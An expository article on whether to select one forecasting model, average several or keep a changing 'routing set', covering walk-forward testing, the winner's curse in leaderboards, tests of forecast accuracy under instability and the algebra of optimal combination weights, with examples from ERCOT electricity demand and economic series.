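# Keeping Several Forecasting Models Instead of One: Dynamic Selection, Combination and Routing Sets

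## Choosing one forecasting model or keeping several

A forecasting model uses today's data to predict a quantity such as next quarter's inflation or the number of patients a hospital will admit next week. Forecasters usually have several models for the same quantity, and the models' forecasts differ. A forecaster can select the model with the best record and ignore the rest, or combine the forecasts into one, usually by averaging. A third option is to keep a few models and change which ones as conditions change. It is hard to decide how many to keep when the models' ranking shifts over time, because a model that was accurate in one set of conditions may not be in another.

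ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, for example, forecasts electricity demand for each of the next 168 hours and updates the forecast every hour. *Board Education* (Woodfin and Billo, 2024), a presentation to ERCOT's directors, lists six such forecasts and a seventh, labelled M, that averages them. ERCOT's *Load* page publishes every model's forecast and shows which one the operators were using at the time. The six are less varied than they look, because four of them come from the same underlying model and differ only in the weather forecast they use. Two of those four deliberately use the most extreme weather forecast for each zone.

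### Forecasts and losses

A smaller utility might have three models for forecasting tomorrow's peak demand. A weekly rule copies the peak from the same day last week, a regression predicts demand from temperature, and a neural network uses both kinds of information. The pool is the set of all models available to the forecaster, in this case these three. The forecast origin is the last date for which the forecaster has data, and the horizon is the time from the origin to the date being forecast. Accuracy can differ by horizon, so ERCOT reports its errors separately for three hours, six hours and a day ahead.

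A point forecast is a single number, say 61 gigawatts (GW). A probability forecast attaches a chance to an outcome, say 30% that demand will pass 62 GW. Scoring either kind takes a loss, a number that measures how bad the forecast was once the outcome is in, with lower being better. For point forecasts the usual choice is squared error,

$$L = (y - \hat{y})^2,$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $\hat{y}$ the forecast. Suppose the weekly rule gives 58 GW, the regression 63 and the network 61, and demand turns out to be 60. Their losses are 4, 9 and 1. The plain average of the three forecasts is about 60.7, with a loss of 0.44, lower than any of the three, because the errors fell on both sides of the truth and partly cancelled. Had the outcome been 57, all three would have been too high, and the average would have lost to the weekly rule.

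Brier loss does the same job for the probability of a yes-or-no event. It equals $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 30% forecast costs 0.09 if demand stays below 62 GW and 0.49 if it does not. If the true chance is $q$, the expected loss from stating $p$ is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Shading a probability up or down therefore never helps on average. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule.

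A model is best only for a particular loss, forecast horizon and range of dates. Changing the loss can change the ranking. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that squared error rewards forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes, while absolute error rewards forecasting the median, and the two differ in skewed data.

### Walk-forward testing

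A fair record of a model's accuracy includes only forecasts that someone could actually have made at the time. In walk-forward testing, also known as rolling-origin evaluation, the tester picks a past date as the origin, fits each model on data up to that date, forecasts, records the loss, then moves the origin forward and repeats. With an expanding window, the training data grows at every step, which suits short series. A rolling window keeps the training data at a constant length by dropping the oldest observations, which may no longer describe the present.

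The usual mistake is data leakage, in which information from after the forecast origin slips into the forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues give a subtle example, a one-day-ahead model that uses summary statistics for the whole current day. Nobody can run it until midnight, so for an office that closes at five it is really a same-day model. Smoothing or rescaling a whole series before splitting it into training and test periods also leaks information. ERCOT also runs its current demand models on the weather that actually occurred, which it calls a backcast. This is useful for separating the demand models' error from the weather forecasts' error, but it cannot show how well the models would have forecast, since nobody had that weather data in advance.

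A forecaster choosing among models on 1 June may likewise use only the losses known by that date. At a horizon of seven days, forecasts made in the last week of May can't be scored yet, so the record of losses always lags by the length of the horizon.

### Breaks and regimes

Rankings can change for two different reasons. A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data. Woodfin and Billo describe something close to one in Texas. Demand used to follow mainly from weather, hour and weekday, but a large part of it now responds to prices and charges, through smart-thermostat programmes and cryptocurrency data centres that cut their consumption on expensive days. The people who control those cuts follow different rules and keep changing them. A model fitted to the older, passive demand has a record from a grid that no longer exists. (The real change was gradual, and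 a clean break on a single date is an idealisation.)

A regime is a period or condition in which the models' relative accuracy stays roughly the same. Regimes can recur. For example, demand from large flexible users in Texas follows a yearly pattern. Butler reports in *Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* that these users can cut demand steeply from early afternoon between June and September, when their consumption at the monthly peak determines their transmission charges. In other months their daytime use usually varies little, though larger cuts are possible as solar output fades.

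How a forecaster should treat old losses depends on whether the change is a break or a recurring regime. After a break, the forecaster should discount them. In a recurring regime, last summer's losses may be better evidence about this summer than last month's. The two are hard to tell apart at the start, since a few large errors in early June are consistent with either. A test period should at least cover the regimes that matter. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) uses a full year of test data so that fluctuations within the year do not drive the results. Breaks are harder to test for. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that even walk-forward testing will grossly underestimate the error to come if a break lies in the future and nothing like it appears in the data.

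### Four policies

| Policy | What the forecaster does | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed best | Picks the model with the lowest past loss once and keeps it | A past that resembles the future | The ranking changes and the choice stays |
| Rolling best | Picks the model with the lowest loss over a recent window, again at each date | A window long enough to even out luck and short enough to be current | Switches late after a real change, or switches on noise |
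| Combination of the whole pool | Averages every model's forecast | No record for equal weights; a record of errors for estimated weights | Weak models drag the average down, or all the models err together |
| Routing set | Keeps the models it judges competitive under current conditions, usually combining them | Losses under comparable conditions, and a way to recognise the present condition | Misjudges the condition, or drops a model just before conditions favour it |

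The term "routing set" comes from *Risk-Sensitive Specialist Routing for Volatility Forecasting* (Zhong, 2026), a study of exchange-traded funds, but the practice is older. Forecasters have long spoken of trimming, which means discarding the most extreme forecasts or the weakest models before averaging, and of subset selection. In *Choosing Among Competing Econometric Forecasts*, Swanson and Zeng (1997) selected a "best" group of forecasts to combine using a statistical criterion that penalises extra terms, and in their simulations this beat the simple average. The newer term places more emphasis on a membership that changes with conditions. The number of models in the set is its width. A routing set of width one switches between single models, and one as wide as the pool combines every model.

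Suppose that in the eight mild months the weekly rule has an average squared error of 1, the regression 4 and the network 3, and that in the four hot months, June to September, the errors are 9, 2 and 3. A forecaster who picks a single best model in spring would choose the weekly rule. Over the whole year, the network has the lowest average squared error, 3.0, although it is not the best model in any month.

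Rolling best, with a one-month window, uses the wrong model in June and again in October. The result for an average depends on diversity, which is how much the models' errors differ, so the table gives two extremes, unrelated errors and errors that always rise and fall together. The routing set here uses the weekly rule alone in mild months and an equal average of the regression and the network in hot months.

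| Average squared error over the year | Unrelated errors | Errors that move together |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed best (weekly rule) | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Rolling best, one-month window | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Equal average of all three | 1.11 | 3.06 |
| Routing set, regime recognised at once | 1.08 | 1.49 |
| Routing set, regime recognised a month late | 1.79 | 2.24 |

When the models' errors are unrelated, knowing the regime perfectly is almost no better than averaging all the models, and recognising it a month late is clearly worse. When the errors move together, the routing set beats averaging whether it recognises the regime immediately or a month late, because averaging no longer cancels much error and the weak models add their own. Real pools lie somewhere between these two cases. The example also makes rolling best look better than it would be in practice, because the monthly losses contain no noise.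 With noisy losses, a one-month window would sometimes also pick the wrong model in the middle of a regime.

### Combination and model averaging

Writers often use "forecast combination" and "model averaging" interchangeably. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of work, separates them by purpose. Model averaging weights models to reflect uncertainty about which one is right, and it serves estimation as well as forecasting. For example, an analyst might average over several regressions to estimate how much one extra degree of heat adds to demand, without forecasting any particular day. Forecast combination makes a single forecast from several, which can come from any source, including a regression, an expert's guess or a model average.

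The difference matters for a forecaster who buys a forecast from a vendor, as ERCOT was about to do in June 2024. The buyer may have no access to the vendor's model or its parameters but can still average the vendor's forecasts with others. The weights also differ in meaning. In Bayesian model averaging, a weight is the probability that a model is the true one, given the data. A combination weight is not such a probability, so it can make sense to give a large weight to a model that is certainly wrong if its errors offset those of the others.

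### From Galton's ox to the first competitions

In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess the dressed weight of an ox. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards and published the median of the 787 usable guesses as 1207 pounds, against a true weight of 1198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's papers and found copying errors in both figures. The median was 1208 and the ox weighed 1197. The mean, which Galton gave only after a reader asked about it, was also 1197. One competitor guessed 1197 too, but an exact guess is partly luck, and nobody could have identified the winner from the cards beforehand. With only one ox, there were also no past errors to use in weighting the guesses.

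Forecasters took up the idea much later, apparently without knowing about the ox. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, credits G. A. Barnard with showing in 1963 that a simple average of two forecasts of airline traffic had a smaller error variance than either. J. M. Bates and Clive Granger made the general case in 1969, in an article that Granger (2001) reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts*. They observed that people with two forecasts usually try to find the better one and discard the other, which is unwise if the aim is a good forecast, because the discarded one "nearly always contains some useful independent information". They proposed weights that depend on past errors, but cautioned that combining need not beat the better forecast if the two forecasts differ only in the form of relationship they assume.

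One of their examples shows how modest the gain can be. Two trend lines, one straight and one exponential, forecast the output of the British gas, electricity and water industries for each year from 1950 to 1965, using only data from earlier years. In a recalculation that Clements reports, the squared errors sum to 263.3 for the straight line and 84.4 for the exponential. A combination with 16% of the weight on the straight line reduces the sum to 78.8, so including the far worse model still helped. But that weight was calculated from the full set of errors, which no forecaster had at the time. Correcting the exponential forecasts alone each year for their average past error reduces the sum to 77.0.

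In a larger comparison in 1974, Paul Newbold and Granger tested methods on 106 series and found that combinations improved accuracy. Hyndman, in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, recounts the reception at the Royal Statistical Society, where one discussant asked whether a combined method might fall "between two stools". Maurice Priestley raised the more serious objection that combining could help only if the main model was inadequate, since a correct model would already be optimal alone. The argument is sound, but it leaves open whether anyone ever has the correct model. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, notes that the case for combining rests on the assumption that forecasters cannot identify the true process.

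After another hostile discussion in 1979, Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon organised a contest that outsiders could enter, now known as the M-competition. *The accuracy of extrapolation (time series) methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported the results for 24 methods and up to 1001 series. Combinations were more accurate on average than the methods they combined, but this does not mean that they beat the best of those methods. Clemen records that the simple average did better than the weighted one, the only other combining scheme in the contest. The ranking of the individual methods varied with the accuracy measure and the forecast horizon. It was harder to see whether the ranking also varied over time, because competition entrants usually forecast each series from a single origin.

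## Why the best model so far may not be the best next

A forecaster who keeps only the model with the lowest past loss needs three things to be true. Past losses must be a good measure of expected loss, the average loss a model would have over many forecasts made under the same conditions. The models' ranking must hold in the period being forecast. And the best model's advantage must be large enough to matter in practice.

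### Luck in the winning record

Suppose a pool holds fourteen equally good models, all with expected loss $\mu$. The measured loss of model $i$ is

$$\hat L_i = \mu + s z_i,$$

where the $z_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and $s$ is the standard deviation of the measurement error. The forecaster picks the lowest $\hat L_i$. If $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that one draw falls below $x$, the chance that all fourteen exceed $x$ is $(1-\Phi(x))^{14}$. That chance is one half at $x = -1.66$, and the smallest of the fourteen draws averages $-1.70$, so

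$$E[\min_i \hat L_i] \approx \mu - 1.7s.$$

The winner looks 1.7 standard deviations better than it is, although it is no better than the other thirteen. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. The effect grows with the number of models, from about 0.6 standard deviations with two to 2.5 with a hundred.

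For demand models with normal errors and an average squared error of 3, the squared errors on individual days have a standard deviation of about 4.2. If the days are independent, $s$ is 4.2 divided by the square root of the number of days. The best of fourteen such models will typically have an average squared error of 1.7 after 30 days, 2.3 after 100 days, and still only 2.6 after a full year. Because rolling best uses a short window, its choice of model depends heavily on luck.

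Real pools differ from this calculation in two ways. Models that share data tend to have large losses on the same days, which reduces the bias. If every pair of measured losses has correlation $\rho$, the bias is $1.7s\sqrt{1-\rho}$, or about $0.54s$ when $\rho$ is 0.9. But large losses also tend to cluster in time, so 100 consecutive days hold less information than 100 independent ones, and $s$ is larger than the simple formula gives, which increases the bias.

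An inflated score harms the choice only when the models' expected losses differ. If those losses are 3.0 and 3.3 and the models have independent records of 100 days, the worse model scores better nearly a third of the time. Picking a single winner also overfits in intensive-care data.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on fourteen benchmarks for large language models, where higher scores are better. They split each benchmark's tasks in half at random 200 times, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The winner's two scores differed by an average of 2.38 percentage points across the benchmarks. They then estimated the inflation using only the first half. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of its tasks, re-ranked the models on each sample, and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the whole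 half. Subtracting that estimate, rescaled for the sample size, cut the difference to 0.73 points.

Because the split was random, both halves represented the same conditions, and selection was the only systematic reason for the winner's score to fall. A forecasting model is chosen on earlier data and used on later data, so its score can also fall because conditions have changed.

### Whether the ranking lasts

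The standard comparison of two forecasting records comes from Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano, who published it in 1995. It takes the loss difference between models A and B at each date,

$$\Delta L_t = L_t^A - L_t^B,$$

averages it over the test period and divides by the standard error of that average. A result far from zero is evidence that one model is better on average. But an average can hide a reversal.

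*Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) compares two models for forecasting the monthly exchange rate between the pound and the dollar, using data since 1973. A random walk, which forecasts no change, has a mean squared error of 0.0245. A model that forecasts the change from the gap between British and American interest rates has a mean squared error of 0.0249. The standard tests find no significant difference, so a forecaster might reasonably keep the simpler random walk. However, the interest-rate model was more accurate in the mid-1980s and lost its advantage afterwards.

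Rossi found that reversal with the fluctuation test from *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2010). The test divides the average loss difference by its standard error in each rolling window and keeps the largest absolute ratio. The critical value allows for the search over many windows. The null hypothesis is that the two models are equally accurate at every date, not just on average. Giacomini and Rossi's one-time reversal test suits an abrupt switch. For each possible break date, it lets the average loss difference take one value before the date and another after it. It then keeps the strongest result, which also gives an estimate of when the switch happened. *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities* (Martins and Perron, 2015) suggests applying ordinary structural-change tests to the mean of the loss differences instead.

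*Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, by Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, shows that the Diebold-Mariano test's rate of false alarms goes to zero in large samples if the expected loss difference moves over time. This happens because the test counts the movement as noise, and the inflated noise estimate can also hide a real difference in average accuracy.

Rossi shows that checking whether a model's parameters have changed can mislead in both directions, and advises testing the losses instead. Suppose each extra degree of heat always adds 0.5 GW to demand, and one model includes this effect while another always forecasts average demand. The first model's advantage in squared error is $0.5^2$ times the variance of temperature, so it rises from 1 to 9 when the standard deviation of temperature rises from 2 degrees to 6, though no parameter has changed. Parameters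 can also shift in ways that offset each other and leave the models' relative accuracy unchanged.

Rossi cites the economist Allan Timmermann's argument that a successful model's lead fades in financial markets because other forecasters soon adopt the model, and their trading removes the pattern it exploited. A lead may also vanish because it was due to chance, since a search over many predictors will turn up some flukes. However, Timmermann and Marco Aiolfi have found some persistence in the relative accuracy of forecasting models.

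All of these tests look back. In June, a forecaster needs to know which model will do better in July given what is known in June. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, built a test around that question. Its null hypothesis is

$$E[\Delta L_{t+1} \mid \mathcal{F}_t] = 0,$$

where $\mathcal{F}_t$ is the information available at date $t$. If the null holds, nobody can predict which forecast will be more accurate. The tester chooses a few variables known at date $t$, written as a vector $h_t$. They might be a constant and the latest loss difference, or an indicator of recession. Under the null, each variable multiplied by the next loss difference averages to zero, and the test measures how far those averages lie from zero relative to their sampling noise.

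The small utility's models show what this adds. The weekly rule's average squared error is 3 lower than the regression's in each of the eight mild months and 7 higher in each of the four hot ones. Over the year the weekly rule is worse by only 0.33, which noise could easily hide. With a constant and a hot-month indicator in $h_t$, regressing the loss difference on $h_t$ gives

$$\widehat{\Delta L} = -3 + 10 \times \text{hot},$$

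where "hot" is 1 from June to September and 0 otherwise. Giacomini and White propose using such a regression to choose: take the weekly rule when the predicted difference is negative and the regression when it is positive. This works only if $h_t$ contains the right variables. Without the season, the test would have little power to find this pattern, and a long list of irrelevant variables would weaken it too.

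Their paper also contains a result that matters when the models seem equally good. For two forecasts $f$ and $g$ of an outcome $y$,

$$(y-f)^2 - (y-g)^2 = (g-f)(2y-f-g).$$

If $f$ and $g$ differ, and the left side has an expected value of zero given everything known today, then the expected value of $y$ must be $(f+g)/2$. So when two different forecasts have the same expected squared error given today's information, their midpoint is a better forecast than either one. A test that fails to reject the null does not establish that the expected errors are equal, since it may have too little data or use the wrong variables. Even so, failing to reject is a poor reason to choose between the forecasts at random.

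Richter and Smetanina (2020), in *Forecast Evaluation and Selection in Unstable Environments*, distinguish which model has done better from which will do better next. They compared two models of the daily variance of IBM's share returns, identical except that one assumes normal errors and the other assumes errors with fatter tails. The Diebold-Mariano test favoured one model, the other or neither, depending on the date the test period began. In one of their simulations, changing only that date moved the test's p-value from 0.005 to 0.81.

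Their method estimates how the mean and variance of the loss difference change through nearly the whole sample, so no starting date has to be chosen. It measures past performance by averaging the estimated means, with less weight on noisy periods. It chooses a model for the next period by estimating the probability that one will have the lower loss, and it clearly favors a model only if the interval around that probability excludes one half. For IBM, the two models' overall records were indistinguishable (p = 0.86). For the day after the sample ended, the fat-tailed model had an estimated 31% chance of having the lower loss, with an interval from 21% to 37%, so the method chose the other model.

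They also forecast four monthly US economic series with data up to December 2019. For industrial production and real personal income, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and an equal average of all the forecasts had the best records. But the random forest was not predicted to rank first for any of the four series in the following month. These predictions cover a single month, so they illustrate the difference between being best so far and being best next, but they don't show that the method chooses well. The probability of winning also ignores the size of the wins. A model whose loss is 1 lower than its rival's on six days out of ten and 4 higher on the other four is more likely to win on any given day, but its average loss is higher.

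### Whether the lead is large enough

Selection can inflate a score by more than the winner's lead. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 entries shared first place with 79.2% in a snapshot from February 2026. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck in selection added 0.9 points to that score. The top score had risen thirteen times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. When the researchers grouped entries whose plausible ranks overlapped, the leading group had thirteen entries. Only two of the fourteen benchmarks they studied had a single leader. Their largest correction for this luck was 3.86 points, on a benchmark with 50 tasks, and their smallest was 0.09 points, on one with 988.

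A model's lead can also depend on what the evaluator chose to measure. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared 25 methods on monthly spending by 1,887 business customers of Field Nation, a marketplace for technical field service that employs both of them. The company's own method takes spending from the same month last year and adjusts it for recent momentum. On the market total, it ranked second of nineteen, and no method was significantly better. On individual customers, it ranked 23rd of 25, and nineteen methods were significantly better. The two comparisons used different methods and test dates, which could explain part of the gap, so Islam and Mohammed repeated both with the same nineteen methods and eight forecast origins. The company's method again ranked second on the total, and it ranked seventeenth on individual customers.

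This happens because swings in individual customers' spending largely cancel in the total. In a typical month the total moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's spending moves by 32%. Almost any method can fit the smooth total, so small differences decide the ranking there. A similar method showed the same reversal on public Walmart sales data, ranking first of seven on total sales and last on individual products in individual stores.

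The ranking also changed with the class of customer and the type of forecast scored. DeepAR, a neural network trained on all the customers together, had the lowest average error but led in only two of the four customer classes, which Islam and Mohammed defined by how often and how unevenly customers buy. The rankings for point forecasts and prediction intervals had a rank correlation of only 0.39. On the Walmart data the correlation was 0.89, so the difference between the rankings may be specific to the company's data and methods. Statistical significance did not show how large a lead was. In the test on the total, which used 126 errors, no method was significantly better than the company's own, while in the test on customers, which pooled 66,068 errors, almost every difference was significant.

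The most accurate forecast may not lead to the best decisions, either. Kim (2026), in *From Forecasting Leaderboards to Deployment Decisions*, studied a traffic system that issues a fixed number of alerts and incurs a penalty whenever the alerts change. A fast-reacting model forecast best and was also the most useful when there was no penalty. With a penalty, a smoother model gave better results in all 100 runs of a representative setting. This example shows how a mismatch can arise, but reveals little about how often it does. Kim also checked 362 combinations of data and settings and found 155 in which the most accurate model was apparently not the most useful. None of the 155 passed all the checks needed to attribute the mismatch to the penalty. In 96 of them, the most accurate and most useful models differed even without a penalty, which is still a reason not to choose by accuracy alone.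 The rest failed because of near-ties, uncertain losses or too little repetition.

If no model is best everywhere, a forecaster can choose one for each series based on its features. *Why Model Selection Fails in Time Series Forecasting* (Akinci and Martinez-Morales, 2026) tested simple rules for doing this on four datasets at two horizons, and the rules picked the most accurate model in one of the eight cases. They assigned ARIMA, a standard statistical model built on past values and errors, to series with little noise and strong dependence on their recent past. Noisy series got a random forest, strongly seasonal series got exponential smoothing, and all others got the naive forecast, which repeats the last value.

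That is weak evidence, because someone guessing at random among four models would get one or none right in eight attempts about 37% of the time. The errors still suggest why the rules failed. On the two datasets where each value most resembled the one before, the naive forecast beat ARIMA, so the rule used a real feature of the data but matched it to the wrong model. On tourism data, three models came within 0.2% of one another. A "wrong" choice among them would have made almost no difference to accuracy, but the study counts it the same as a serious mistake. The study shows that a few rules of thumb fixed in advance can fail, but it leaves open whether a rule learned from many past forecasts would do better.

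### When one model is enough

One model takes less computing time than several and is easier to explain to the people who act on its forecasts. An extra model can add a lot of computing time and little accuracy. In Islam and Mohammed's comparison, the slowest pretrained model took about fifty times as long per series as any other pretrained model and ranked twentieth of 25.

Their data also allow a direct estimate of the accuracy lost by using a single model. The company's selection rule scores every method on each customer's earlier months and averages the forecasts of the best three. The average scaled error was 0.946 with the company's old method alone, 0.724 with the selection rule, and 0.540 with an oracle, a hypothetical chooser that always picks the method that turns out best. The rule therefore closed 55% of the gap between the old method and the oracle. Using DeepAR for every customer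 with enough history closed 52%, and it did better than the rule on customers with rare and uneven spending.

The comparison slightly favors DeepAR because the leaderboard it won includes the months on which it was then scored. The oracle is an unfair standard for both, since it chooses with hindsight and benefits from luck that no real rule could predict. Even so, most of the available gain came from replacing a weak method with a strong one, and much less from choosing separately for each customer.

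The case for keeping one model is strongest when that model has the lowest expected loss in every regime. A rule for switching between single models could then only introduce mistakes. To check for this, a forecaster can count how often Giacomini and White's regression would have predicted a lower loss for the rival. A share near zero supports staying with the current model. In the comparison between the weekly rule and the regression model, the share is a third. Giacomini and White's decision rule allows a threshold, so a forecaster can keep the current model until the rival's predicted advantage is large enough to justify the expense or effort of switching.

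Even a model that beats every rival in every regime may lose to an average that includes those rivals. Similarly, a weighted average of Bates and Granger's two trend lines beat the better of the two.

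## Averaging forecasts and estimating the weights

Whether an average forecast beats the best model in it depends on the weights. The best weights depend on the size of each model's errors and on how strongly the errors of different models are correlated.

### The best weights when the error variances are known

Take two unbiased forecasts, meaning that their errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ average zero. Their error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are then the same as their expected squared errors. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors. A combination with weight $w$ on the first forecast and $1-w$ on the second has the error $we_1+(1-w)e_2$, and the variance of that error is

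$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{D}, \qquad D = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

$D$ is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. It also determines the cost of using the wrong weight, since

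$$V(w) = V(w^*) + D\,(w-w^*)^2.$$

Suppose the error variances are 1 and 2 and the correlation is 0.5. Then $D$ is about 1.59, the best weight on the better model is about 0.82, and the combined variance is about 0.95. Equal weights give about 1.10, which is worse than using the better model alone. The table repeats the calculation for two other correlations. The weights in its "inverse-variance" column are proportional to one over each model's error variance and don't depend on the correlation. With these variances, the better model gets two-thirds of the weight.

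| Correlation of errors | Better model alone | Equal weights | Inverse-variance weights | Best weights | Best weight on the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 1.23 | 0.84 | 1.60 |

An equal average beats the better of two models only if the other is not too much worse. With uncorrelated errors, the worse model's error variance can be up to three times the better model's. The limit falls to 1.70 times at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.11 times at 0.9.

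In the last row, the best weight on the better model is 1.60, so the worse model gets −0.60. This makes sense if the two models tend to err in the same direction and the worse one errs by more. When the worse model's forecast is higher, both are probably too high, so the combined forecast goes below the better model's by 0.6 of the gap between them. For both weights to lie between zero and one, the correlation must be smaller than the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016, *The forecast combination puzzle*). Here that ratio is 0.71. Negative weights are risky if the correlation is uncertain. A forecaster who used 1.60 and −0.60 when the true correlation was 0.5 would get a variance of 1.92, almost as bad as the worse model alone.

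For $m$ forecasts, collect the error variances and covariances in a matrix $\Sigma$ and write $\iota$ for a column of $m$ ones. The task is to minimise $w'\Sigma w$ with weights that sum to one. At the minimum, $\Sigma w$ must be proportional to $\iota$, so

$$w^* = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\iota}{\iota'\Sigma^{-1}\iota}, \qquad V(w^*) = \frac{1}{\iota'\Sigma^{-1}\iota}.$$

With the true $\Sigma$, this combination cannot have a larger variance than the best single model, because putting all the weight on that model is one of the options. If the errors are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to inverse-variance weights.

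Equal weights are exactly optimal when every row of $\Sigma$ has the same sum. Equal variances and equal correlations are sufficient for this but not necessary. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, give an example with four equally accurate forecasts, each with a correlation of $r_1$ with two of the others and $r_2$ with the third.

Forecasters have to estimate $\Sigma$, which has 105 separate entries for the pool of fourteen models in the earlier example. Clive Granger and Ramu Ramanathan showed in 1984 that a forecaster can get the weights by regressing past outcomes on past forecasts. If the weights must sum to one and the regression has no constant, the result is the same as putting the estimated $\Sigma$ into the formula. A regression with a constant and unrestricted weights can also correct a bias, such as when a model's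 forecasts are always 2 GW too high. But it has more numbers to estimate, and forecasts of the same quantity are usually so similar that their effects are hard to separate. Wang and colleagues review comparisons in which regressions that ruled out negative weights did at least as well as the simple average and better than the other regressions.

### Why an average beats its typical member

There is also an exact relation between the loss of an average and the losses of its members, which holds for every single forecast and needs no assumptions about bias or correlation. Let the forecasts be $f_i$, with weights $w_i$ that sum to one, and let $\bar f = \sum_i w_i f_i$ be the combination. Each member's error splits into two parts:

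$$y - f_i = (y-\bar f) - (f_i - \bar f).$$

Square both sides, multiply by $w_i$ and add up over the members. The cross term is $-2(y-\bar f)\sum_i w_i(f_i-\bar f)$, and it vanishes because the weighted deviations from $\bar f$ sum to zero. Rearranging gives

$$(y-\bar f)^2 = \sum_i w_i (y-f_i)^2 - \sum_i w_i (f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance around the average forecast. Machine-learning researchers call this the ambiguity decomposition.

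The small utility's three forecasts of 58, 63 and 61 GW have a spread of 4.22. When demand was 60, their average loss was 4.67, so the equal average had a loss of 0.44. If demand had been 57, their average loss would have been 17.67 and the equal average's loss 13.44. With non-negative weights the spread can't be negative, so the combination's loss never exceeds its members' average loss, though it can exceed the best member's. In the two-model example with a correlation of 0.5, the members' average variance is 1.5 and the expected spread is 0.40, which leaves the variance of 1.10 found above.

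Disagreement among the members therefore helps only if it doesn't come with larger errors. Adding an absurd forecast to the pool increases the spread, but it increases the average loss by more unless its error happens to offset the others'. When all the members have the same expected loss, this trade-off disappears and the best fixed weights are those that maximise expected spread. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves this for a broader family of losses. For squared error, the expected spread is

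$$\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\, E(f_i-f_j)^2.$$

If the forecasts are equally accurate and every pair disagrees by the same amount on average, averaging reduces the error most when the weights are equal. A forecaster with no evidence that some models are more accurate, or more alike, than others therefore has a good reason to use the plain average.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Even when forecasters have such evidence, weights based on it often do no better than equal weights, although in theory they should. Stock and Watson (2004) named this the forecast combination puzzle in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. They used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country, and made a separate forecast of output growth from each predictor. The individual forecasts were unstable over time and across countries, and on average they were less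 accurate than a simple model that used only past growth. Combinations of them often beat that model. The most successful combinations, including the plain mean, responded least to the forecasts' recent performance. Stock and Watson found this hard to reconcile with the standard theory, which assumes that conditions stay the same, so that a forecast's past accuracy should help predict its future accuracy.

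Similar results come from other fields. In *Forecast combination puzzle in the HAR model*, a simple average greatly improved forecasts of the volatility of the Dow Jones share index at every horizon. Wang and colleagues report that in the M4 competition, which had 100,000 series and was much larger than the original M-competition, an equal-weight combination placed third on the yearly series and the median of four simple models placed sixth overall for point forecasts. Simple averages were therefore still competitive, but the top three entries all learned from the whole collection of series. The runner-up, FFORMA, used features of each series to set the weights.

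### Errors in the estimated weights

An estimated weight differs from the best one, which raises $V(w)$. If the estimate is right on average and independent of the errors being forecast, the expected increase is $D$ times the variance of the estimate. Equal weights avoid this increase because they don't have to be estimated. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to this increase. The effect is clearest when the best weights are equal, since an estimate can then only move the forecaster away from them.

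Estimating one weight from $T$ past errors adds about $V(w^*)/T$ to the variance. To see why, write the combined error as $e_2 - w(e_2-e_1)$. Choosing $w$ is then a regression of $e_2$ on $e_2-e_1$, and the variance of the estimated slope is about $V(w^*)/(TD)$. Multiplying by $D$ gives the cost. Equal weights cost $D(\tfrac12-w^*)^2$ instead. Comparing the two, estimation pays once

$$T > \frac{4\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)}{(\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2)^2}.$$

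With variances of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.5, the threshold is only six past errors, although the approximation is rough with so few errors. If the second variance is 1.2 instead, the threshold is 90. A quarterly economic series takes more than 22 years to produce that many errors, and using equal weights throughout that period would raise the variance by only about 1%.

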